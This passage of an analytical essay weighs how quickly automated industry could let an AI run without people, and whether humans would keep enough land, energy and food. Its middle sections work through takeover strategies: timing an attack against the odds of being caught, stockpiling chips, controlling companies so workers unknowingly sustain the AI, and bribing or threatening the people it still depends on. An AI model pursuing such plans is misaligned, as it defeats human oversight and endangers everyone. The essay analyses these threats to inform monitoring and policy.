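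He expects that going from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them unable to do much useful work. Precision gears are the parts in shortest supply. A typical humanoid needs six gears of one kind and four of another, and the world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year, enough of each for about 500,000 robots. But gear factories can expand. If robots became useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million robots a year by the end of 2030.

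If factories then made 5 million humanoids in 2031 and doubled their output every year, they would have made 155 million by the end of 2035. The total would reach Lee's lower figure in eight years, just within Cotra's ten years, provided the early robots still worked. Cotra thinks millions of robots might be enough, and if so, her forecast could still be right even with a delay of a few years.

For an AI, acquiring unwritten know-how may be harder than building robots. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know details that the textbooks leave out, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because the chip shortage makes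 it profitable. She also expects later systems to learn new tasks quickly from textbooks and their own mistakes. Her first answer works only if AI does these jobs before the specialists disappear, so an AI that wanted to be self-sufficient would have to spend years working alongside them.

Someone also has to do the small jobs in awkward places, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables, crawling under floors to connect them, and attending to a jammed machine at a mine in Chile. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap specialised machines and pay a person to do the rest, because a robot that could do the rest would cost more than the person. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many such tasks at once, as language models did with essays, conversation and programming.

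I think Lee's best argument is his point about the last few percent, because a company can make excellent profits without becoming fully automatic. His confidence about the next twenty years is harder to justify, because Starship and Waymo, which he also cites, grew slowly when human engineers did nearly all the engineering, and AI now does a growing share of it. Ten years is possible, but only if several industries automate at the same time without a long delay in any of them.

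### How fast such an industry could grow

Machines don't have to be fully self-sufficient to multiply quickly, as the lunar factory shows. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of growth once AI can do the thinking.

1. AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and earpieces. Better workers might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers who move to manual jobs might double it again. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

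2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories.

3. Very small machines, which can copy themselves much faster than large ones, build almost anything.

They estimate the speed of the robot stage in two ways. One is to compare what factories produce with what factories cost. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The essay prints both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that value went into new factories, they would double in

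5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times as fast, so they estimate about a year or less.

The other method calculates how soon a robot earns back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace does six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would stretch this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management might then halve it, so this method also gives about a year. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the note's appendix concludes with more cautious doubling times of "a few years".

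Comparing factories with their output is crude, because much of that output is consumer goods such as shampoo and refrigerators, and because new factories also need mines, roads and power stations. Readers on LessWrong raised further objections to *The Industrial Explosion*. One noted that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make more panels, which takes around a year with present technology. Another expected energy and raw material prices to rise sharply. Others thought growth would be faster than estimated, because a superintelligence would find better technology, and someone replied to the point about solar panels that duckweed doubles within days on sunlight.

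### Counting what every industry needs

Binder's method deals with the missing mines and power stations. It uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. For each industry, the economy has to produce enough to satisfy

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in place,

where *g* is the growth rate. Von Neumann showed how to find the highest *g* that every industry can sustain at once.

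Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which 100 machines make 90 new ones a year. Production uses up the equivalent of 20, and another 10 replace machines that have worn out. The remaining 60 add to the total, so *g* is 0.6 and the number of machines doubles in about 14 months (0.693 ÷ 0.6 years). Today's economy doesn't grow like this because extra machines would have no workers to run them. Binder assumes AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, so factories can make the workers too.

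Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American methods could double its physical output in about a year. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. His longer technical series gives a range of results.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, plants running at emergency rates | 1.2 years |
| Everything reinvested, plants running every hour of the week | 9 months |
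| Some output consumed, emergency rates | 2.2 years |
| Some output consumed, every hour of the week | 1.2 years |
| Production methods chosen to suit cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The first four rows come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* and allow for construction delays and more expensive mining. The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which assumes the economy can go back to older methods that used more labour and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. Part 3 also leaves out things that only human workers need, such as offices.

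Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is right, since 168 hours a week at $30 an hour is $5,040, which adds up to $30,000 in 5.95 weeks. But the calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and computing. A robot that worked half the time at half a person's speed would take about 24 weeks to pay for itself. The $30,000 price also depends on mass production. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts today's humanoids at about $100,000 and suggests costs might fall by 20 percent each time production doubles. At that rate, the price would reach $30,000 once production had grown about 40-fold.

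Binder's estimate of the growth rate hardly depends on the robot's price. Robots would be a small part of the equipment in an automated economy, and most of the doubling time is spent reproducing everything else, so a robot can pay for itself in weeks while the economy takes a year to double.

The economy would also need time to shift production, because today it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, energy production can't double in the first two years after full automation, even if people's consumption stays fixed. It takes about four years to double, and the next doubling takes about two.

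### Where the growth might stall

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the tables describe how quickly equipment could reproduce itself if machines did every job, and Cotra and Lee disagree about whether they will.

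Economists have studied what happens if machines do most tasks but not all of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" restrain explosive growth. A car plant with unlimited engines can't finish more cars than it has brakes for, and an economy can similarly stall on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that workers can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to move for them, even if that means an accountant in Ohio repairing mining equipment in Chile.

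Chips are the most likely weak link. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, considers AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. Even with capable humanoid robots, the engineer expects production of advanced chips to grow by only 17 to 18 percent a year over the next two or three years, compared with 14 percent now. At that rate, production would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. Machines already do most of the work in these factories apart from repairs, so robots would add little. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and engineers can wait months to learn whether a change has worked, because each wafer passes through thousands of steps.

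In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder answers that chip factories are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could build many more of them early to make up for the delays. Binder's own model also shows energy production failing to double in the period the engineer considers, so the two forecasts conflict mostly over what happens afterwards. The engineer has direct experience of chipmaking, while Binder's tables average it with simpler manufacturing, so a doubling time of several years for advanced chips is a reasonable guess until somebody builds the factories faster.

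Other economic work leaves the possibility open. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise economic growth dramatically even if AI did no research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted.

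### Machines too small to see

An AI might do without most of this industry by developing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Small things can reproduce faster because they have less to build and their materials travel shorter distances. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit flies within days and rats in about six weeks, and Forethought uses these figures to suggest that doubling in days or weeks may eventually be possible. Ordinary machines might also copy themselves faster if they were smaller. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimated that a machine shop able to copy itself in about a year could do it in about five weeks if it ran non-stop, used cheaper equipment and were a fifth of the normal size.

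Cotra describes a separate route to self-sufficiency, in which a superintelligence could direct people and robots in a laboratory until they produced something small and partly biological that spread without a supply chain. Yudkowsky's story about molecules ordered by post is an example. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way to do this, but thinks it might take decades. Bacteria prove that microscopic replicators are possible, but not that anyone can make one that follows instructions and builds computers.

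In 2000, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast such replicators could consume the living world. He assumed that they would use about 100 million joules for every kilogram they converted, and that nearly all of this energy would become heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. If they finished in two months, they would give off heat ten times as fast. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect them early in every case he examined. The 20-month limit applies to replicators that try to avoid detection while consuming everything, so it gives less protection against an AI that needed only a few tonnes of them, or one that no longer tried to avoid detection.

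### Killing the people who run the power stations

Like Cotra, AI Impacts points out that an AI would destroy itself if it killed everyone before it could keep itself running. An AI with long-term goals would first have to be confident that it could run its whole supply chain, and it could become confident only by practising. Making chips and maintaining a power grid are much harder to hide than a change of motive, so the practice would give people a warning.

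A commenter objected that this overlooks partial solutions that an AI would find if it really tried, such as storing spare chips. If processors last about six years in use, an AI that ran only a tenth of them at a time could keep going for up to 60 years, provided the stored ones didn't deteriorate. Solar panels also last for decades. If Byrnes is right that a single graphics card could run a mind with human ability, the AI wouldn't need many chips. With enough robots to keep repairing one another, it could spend those decades learning to make new chips. Cotra's definition requires growth without limit, but an AI with no remaining opponents might only need to survive and recover slowly.

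It would still be taking a large risk, which waiting could reduce. Suppose an AI would have a 60 percent chance of surviving alone if it acted now, and a 95 percent chance after five more years of robot building. If people have a 20 percent chance of catching it during those years, waiting gives it a 76 percent chance (0.8 × 0.95) and is the better choice. If people have a 40 percent chance of catching it, waiting gives it only a 57 percent chance, so acting now is better. Good monitoring is therefore most useful while an AI's chance of surviving alone is still close to zero, because then it can't gain by acting early.

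In the meantime, the AI could get people to work for it. Cotra imagines workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could persuade so many people in so many countries.

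But it might not have to persuade them to do anything unusual. A miner in Chile doesn't usually know who will use the copper, and most people already take instructions from companies whose owners they have never met. If an AI controlled the companies, the workers could keep it running by doing their jobs. To stop it, they would have to find out that an AI was in control and then act together.

That power is greatest where only a few suppliers make something AI needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government that stopped their export and repair could limit an AI's growth far more than millions of miners could, because each miner would have to decide whether to strike. Yamakawa notes that people could delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this leverage, but warns that an AI designed to preserve itself might then see them as opponents.

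### Would people see it coming?

A build-out on this scale would be very hard to miss. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor, as much as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. The Samsung engineer expects new chip factories and equipment orders to give years of warning. A laboratory developing microscopic replicators would be much easier to hide.

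People might see the factories and still not stop them, because they would look like an economic boom. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as quickly as they can, because automated work would be faster and cheaper. Binder thinks that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. In *AI 2027*, the governments themselves approve the robot factories. A robot factory also looks the same whether or not the AI running it is loyal.

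People could keep some control by reserving one essential job for themselves, such as maintaining the machines that print chips or operating the main switches of the power grid. This might cost little, because a few thousand workers could do the job. It would work best where one country controls the only supplier. But companies would have a strong reason to find ways to operate without these workers, and an AI with enough influence over the workers would already have escaped this control.

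### What would settle the dispute

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones on the way to full automation. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely produce something without any people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. Cotra applies all three to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power stations and everything else AI runs on. Adequacy in production roughly corresponds to self-sufficiency. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy and could reach supremacy within about five years, after which production would depend mainly on installing enough AI and building enough robots.

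The number of people AI depends on would be an even more direct measure. Cotra guesses that it is in the tens of millions today, and would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number each year. Once the number falls to a few thousand, an AI might be able to bribe or threaten enough of them to keep itself running. The map should also show where they work, since a thousand people in one city are easier to control than the same number spread across a thousand mines.

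Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost and how easily owners can repair them. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought mostly specialised machines, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential for the remaining tasks. Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress, but would forecast a later date if general-purpose robots stopped improving. She would also like to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million, because that would show whether the obstacle is money or knowledge.

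Researchers could cheaply test whether robots are limited by their AI or their bodies by having skilled technicians operate today's best robots from another room to repair real factory equipment. If the technicians did nearly as well as they do with their own hands, better AI would be enough to make the robots useful. If they failed at most repairs, Brooks and Lee would be right that the bodies need to improve first.

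Companies could also close a data centre and its power supply to people for a year, with robots and a stock of spare parts inside, and record when something broke that the robots couldn't fix. Later trials could add the factory that makes the spare parts, and then the mine that supplies the factory. AI Impacts warns that asking a very capable AI to prove it can rebuild itself would be dangerous, so it would be safer to run the trials early, with weaker systems and one link of the chain at a time. Cotra's ten years would look much too short if the data centre trial still ended within weeks in 2030, while Lee's fifty would look much too long if robots kept the whole chain from mine to data centre running for a year.

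## Would people be left with enough to live on?

A machine industry that could run without people would harm them only once it took something they need. Eight billion people use about 100 watts of food energy each, or about 0.8 terawatts in total (a terawatt is a trillion watts). According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts. Demand has grown six-fold in 75 years, doubling about every 29 years.

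The Earth absorbs far more than this from the sun, about 121,000 terawatts, or 238 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface (calculated from figures in Balbi and Lingam (2024), *Waste Heat and Habitability*). Going from 19 to 121,000 terawatts takes about 13 doublings, which would take nearly 400 years at close to the historical rate. At the one-year doubling time that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, it would take 13 years, plus a few more for the economy to change over.

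### How hot the Earth would get

People would be in trouble well before the last doubling, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam put the heat from today's energy use at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. In their simple climate model, releasing Q watts of heat per square metre eventually warms the Earth by

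288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1] degrees,

where 288 is the present average temperature in kelvins (about 15°C). The table applies this to the thresholds they discuss, assuming that the energy comes from fuel or nuclear power.

| Level reached | Doublings from today | Years, if energy use doubles yearly | Years, if it doubles every 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat equals today's greenhouse forcing (0.8°C of warming) | 6 | 6 | 180 |
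| 6°C of warming, which might collapse ecosystems worldwide | 9 | 9 | 270 |
| 12°C, too hot for people across much of the Earth | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| 42°C, when the planet could start losing its water | 12 | 12 | 360 |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 13 | 13 | 390 |

The model leaves out any further greenhouse gases, so Balbi and Lingam expect it to underestimate the warming. It also gives only final temperatures. Oceans take years to warm, so an industry that doubled every year could double several times after passing a limit before thermometers showed it.

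Solar power might not help much. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels with no losses would add only 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power, because the Earth would have absorbed the other 70 percent of that sunlight anyway. But a black panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity needs five times the area for the same power, so it adds 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Paler panels on dark ground would add much less heat. An industry could also move into space, where its heat wouldn't warm the Earth.

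### Land and water

A solar-powered industry on Earth would probably run short of land before it overheated the planet. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. At that rate, supplying the 19 terawatts the world uses today would take 1.9 million square kilometres, about the area of Mexico. If energy use then doubled twice, the panels would cover nearly as much land as the Sahara. After three doublings they would cover about as much as all the world's cropland (about 16 million square kilometres), and after a little over six, every continent.

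Better panels would postpone this, since doubling their efficiency allows one more doubling of output. Electric machinery would also help. According to the Energy Institute's review, two-thirds of the world's energy supply is now wasted as heat, so an efficient electric industry might do the same work with a third of the energy, which would allow about one and a half more doublings. Binder also expects slower growth without fossil fuels, with doubling times closer to two years than one. Together these changes could easily extend six years to fifteen, but they don't remove the limit.

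The 0.8 terawatts of energy in the food people eat is far less than the sunlight needed to grow it, because crops turn very little sunlight into food. The world's cropland receives between 2,000 and 3,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an industry left people only 0.8 terawatts of sunlight for their fields, they would harvest a few ten-thousandths of the normal crop.

Fresh water is scarcer than sunlight but easier to replace. Farms withdraw roughly 2,800 cubic kilometres a year, out of about 40,000 that flow through rivers and aquifers. Removing a terawatt of heat by evaporation uses about 13 cubic kilometres a year, so cooling today's whole energy supply this way would take about 250. After six doublings of that supply, it would take 16,000, which would dry up many rivers. But desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so replacing all the water farms use would take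 only about 1.1 terawatts, plus the energy to pump it inland. Machines can also use seawater or air for cooling. A rich machine economy could therefore avoid a water shortage in many ways, but only if someone were willing to pay for them.

People already compete with machines for power and water on a small scale, although other people own the machines. The Energy Institute lists data centres and AI among the new drivers of electricity demand. In 2026, local opponents of new data centres objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. People can refuse data centres as long as companies need their permission. Local refusals may do little to limit total growth, though, because a company refused in one town can often build in another.

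To find out early whether a shortage was coming, governments could publish each year how much land new power stations had taken, what used to be on it, and how much of the output went to people. If construction stayed in deserts and slowed after two doublings, it would not threaten anyone's food.

### Conditions that only living things need

An industry could also make the Earth unlivable by changing conditions other than heat, land and water. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, add oxygen, air pressure, radiation, poisons in air and water, and complex food. People need all of these to stay within narrow limits. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only inside equipment that keeps the conditions right.

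Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people couldn't stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. Their human fragility argument is that most possible future states of the Earth would kill us, so a prepotent AI that nobody had tried to make safe would probably bring about one of them. They compare this with picking a planet at random and hoping to be able to breathe there.

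The number of conditions strengthens the argument. If there are ten, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of ending up outside its limits, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If each has a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent.

However, a machine industry would start from the present Earth rather than produce a planet at random, and it would change some conditions much faster than others. Oxygen, for example, would last a long time. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of it, and burning fuel releases about 14 million joules per kilogram of oxygen used. Even an industry that burned fuel at 1,200 terawatts, 64 times today's energy use, would need more than 400 years to use up the oxygen, assuming it could find enough fuel. Heat would almost certainly kill people first. The argument therefore explains well why extinction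 could happen without anyone intending it, but the chance of extinction depends on which limits growth would reach.

Critch and Krueger agree that care could make a difference. They don't estimate how much would be enough, because that would take a theory of global human safety that nobody has. Environmental scientists could supply part of that theory by working out how many doublings of which industries would push each condition past its limit. If two or three conditions turned out to matter far more than the rest, regulators would have a much easier job than the argument implies.

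### Having work and going hungry

An economist might object that people could still earn a living by trading with machines, even if machines were better at everything. This objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade when each does the work that requires it to give up the least other work.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or bake 100 loaves, and a person can write one report or bake ten loaves. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up only one loaf for each report it writes, while the person gives up ten. If the machine writes a report and trades it to the person for five loaves, it ends up with four more loaves than if it had baked instead, and the person gives up five loaves for the report instead of ten.

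The economist Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid work after AI surpassed them, because its owners would use limited computing power for the most valuable tasks. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a radiologist who does tasks that depend heavily on context, while the computing power that could have done them reads thousands of scans. Econlib also points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly notes that the principle can identify who should do which task, but not whether the pay is enough to live on.

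It might not be enough if machines and people need the same land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. As a solar farm, that area would produce 480 kilowatt-hours a day, or perhaps 240 after building and maintaining the panels. Now suppose a machine needs *m* kilowatt-hours to do what a person does in a day, including the energy it takes to make the machine. Let *h* be the energy that the land behind a day's food could supply instead, and *p* the price of energy. No employer would pay the person more than *m* × *p* for the day, and a landowner wouldn't grow the food for less than *h* × *p*. So

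days of food that a day's work can buy ≤ (m × p) ÷ (h × p) = m ÷ h.

If *m* is 12 and *h* is 240, a day's work buys at most a twentieth of a day's food. The price of electricity cancels out, so lowering it would not help. The person still has a comparative advantage in baking and could find customers all day.

This calculation applies only when machines need more energy than land that isn't farmed can supply. Today they don't, so solar farms take very little farmland. A new way of making food could also change the result. A person needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. If factories could turn electricity into food at 20 percent efficiency, a day's food would take 12 kilowatt-hours, and the wage in the example would just cover it. Research on food that needs little land might therefore protect people's livelihoods more than retraining them would.

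In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe wages as depending on how fast automation advances relative to investment. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. Wages may rise forever if some tasks always remain for people and automation is slow enough, but they collapse if human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier, if machines take over tasks faster than investors build the equipment that would keep displaced workers productive elsewhere. A resource that cannot be manufactured, such as land, can make the fall worse.

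The decline of working horses is the usual warning about what could happen to human workers. Early industry created more work for horses, and the number of horses and mules in the United States rose to about 26 million around 1915. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had spread, about 3 million were left. Horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Binder recalls that the economist Wassily Leontief expected the same to happen to human workers. The analogy describes wages well but not power, because people, unlike horses, can own companies and vote for subsidies.

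*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, notes that he makes an exception for when people and AI compete for a scarce resource such as energy. It adds that jobs might change too quickly for people to learn the new ones. The disagreement is therefore largely about how scarce energy and land would become. Economists could track how many hours of the lowest-paid work it takes to buy a day's food. Smith's optimism would look justified if that number kept falling while AI spread through the economy, but the horse analogy would look much stronger if it rose wherever solar farms were outbidding farmers.

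### Income without wages

People who lose their wages can still eat if they own assets or someone supports them. *AGI will not make labor worthless* describes a hopeful case in which people own the AI systems and spend much of their new wealth on other people's work. It concedes that this does not guarantee a living wage.

There would be enough for everyone for a long time. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that a fully automated economy could do it within a decade or so. If energy use also grew tenfold, the heat released would be about a seventh of today's greenhouse forcing. An economy could therefore make everyone rich and stop growing on Earth well before it made the planet dangerously hot, so any hunger along the way would come from how people and machines divided the output.

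The kind of income matters, though. A pension fixed in dollars would not be enough to live on if machines bid up the price of land. If the price of food doubled every year along with the price of the land it grew on, the pension would buy a thirty-second as much food after five years. Shares in a company that makes appliances might not do much better, because appliances would keep getting cheaper. Farmland would hold its value, and so would a legal right to a certain amount of food, water and power each day. A government could also forbid building on a certain area of farmland, which would keep food affordable for people who own nothing.

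Such a law is easy to write, but a government that got most of its revenue from machines, like one that gets it from oil, would have less reason to keep it. A pension that depends on the goodwill of such a government is much less secure than one that people control themselves. Countries where AI companies come to pay most of the taxes would provide a good early test. If ordinary people's benefits there grew with the economy over several elections, even as fewer of them worked, the case for relying on states would be much stronger. The share of households that could pay for food and energy without wages would show how many people depend on wages.

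### Whether an AI would spare people because it costs little

All of this assumes that people still have some power and their laws still have force. After a takeover that might not be true, and people's survival would depend on what the AI wanted. In 2024 Yudkowsky argued that the size of the solar system is not enough reason for an AI to leave the Earth alone, as some people expect it to. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of the energy if it left a gap for us. Yudkowsky compared this to Bernard Arnault giving you $77, about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault won't do merely because he can afford it.

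The comparison with Arnault shows that an AI with no desire to keep people alive wouldn't leave them enough to live on just because doing so would take few of its resources. But Arnault has given large sums to charity, and an AI that cared even slightly about people might give up the little they need. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares) assumes that the AI is completely indifferent. Such an AI would burn plants and animals for energy, block the sunlight, and get rid of people before they could build a rival superintelligence.

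Christiano replied beneath the essay that Soares had left out the most important issue. He guessed that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, mainly by delaying its expansion by about a month. If the reachable universe takes around 10 billion years to become unreachable, a month's delay loses roughly one part in 120 billion, which is within his range. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends more than that on all sorts of things it barely cares about, including gods that most people don't believe in. Christiano finds it hard to be confident that an AI that developed among people would care about them less than that.

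He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. An AI might kill people because it was fighting another AI, because it was too weak to win otherwise, or because their survival got in the way of something it wanted. Redwood Research similarly expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AI takes over, and it puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points. Redwood thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI would have small motives to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that those motives would fail if they existed. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that the motives exist and are enough.

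Competition is a serious reason an AI might not spare people, because it increases how much the AI would give up by doing so. Suppose two AI systems each run an industry that doubles every year, and one waits a month to move people to safety. From then on it is about 6 percent smaller than its rival (1 − 2^(−1/12) = 0.056). If it waits a year, it is half the size. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources to spare people would accept neither loss. Sparing people therefore requires only a small sacrifice if the AI has no serious rivals, or if several AIs agree to wait together, but not otherwise.

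Even a billionth of everything an AI could ever reach might be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. If the AI valued each extra galaxy as much as the last, a mild fondness for people would have to outweigh everything it could gain from those stars. Christiano's argument works best if the AI values each additional galaxy less than the last, or if it has many separate wishes and sets aside a little for each.

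Whether people had enough to live on would also depend on what the AI preserved. Soares thinks an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans and make an improved imitation of us. Redwood Research notes that a very slight concern for people might keep them in a shelter while the oceans boiled outside. They would have enough to live on, but only a miserable remnant of what they had before.

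*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online reply from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, and compares hoping for survival to hoping for a miracle cure after drinking poison. A slim hope of rescue is no reason to drink the poison. But the reply doesn't address the calculation of the resources needed to keep people alive. Soares's view that even slight concern is almost as hard to produce as full alignment also needs more support than he gives, since people care slightly about many weak creatures without anyone having designed them to.

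Researchers could test present systems for slight concern by giving agents tasks in which protecting a bystander lowers their score, and reducing the loss in steps from 10 percent to a thousandth of a percent. If agents started protecting the bystander once the loss was small, and kept doing so when racing a rival, Christiano's view would gain support. The result would still come from systems much weaker than those that could take most of the resources people need.

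### Trade and legal rights

People who couldn't count on an AI to care about them might offer it something in return for peace. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that comparative advantage would give an AI a reason to trade with them only if it couldn't take what they have. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an extreme example, in which an AI wants cat videos and can make vastly more of them with a person's energy than the person can. Even if the person offers it a hundred videos a day, the AI does better by trying to seize the energy with a one in 50,000 chance of success. Trade protects people when an attack is likely to fail or would lose the AI a lot.

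In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by destroying the other first, although both would be better off at peace. They propose changing these incentives by giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. The two sides could then make many small, profitable deals, and each would stand to lose future deals if it attacked.

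Suppose peace is worth 3 points a year to each side. A surprise attack brings the attacker 5 points in the first year and then 1 point a year, because the two sides stay at war. If each side counts next year's points at a fraction *d* of this year's, peace is better when

3 ÷ (1 − d) > 5 + d ÷ (1 − d), which simplifies to d > 0.5.

So any reasonably patient AI would keep the peace. But if the attack wins outright and brings 5 points every year, peace is never better for the AI. Legal rights could therefore reduce the danger in the years before AI can win, and would also give AI systems a reason to report rivals planning an attack. These rights would help much less once one system could defeat everyone.

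*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give AI systems permanent ownership of their own weights and of the computers they need to exist. It argues that an AI's main reason for taking over is that people can switch it off, and that many separate systems with secure rights would keep one another in check. But such rights might make it illegal to switch an AI off just when people needed to. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts constantly balance one human right against another and could do the same here, with a fair procedure to decide when to shut an AI down. For a fast-moving system, the law would have to allow a shutdown before the hearing, much as police can arrest a suspect before trial.

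None of these proposals settles who gets the farmland. A law that protects an AI's property also lets it buy more, and an AI that never breaks a contract could still outbid people for their food supply. If legislators give AIs a secure claim to the computers they need to exist, they should also give people an equally secure claim to the land and water they need to live, and ban the sale of either claim.
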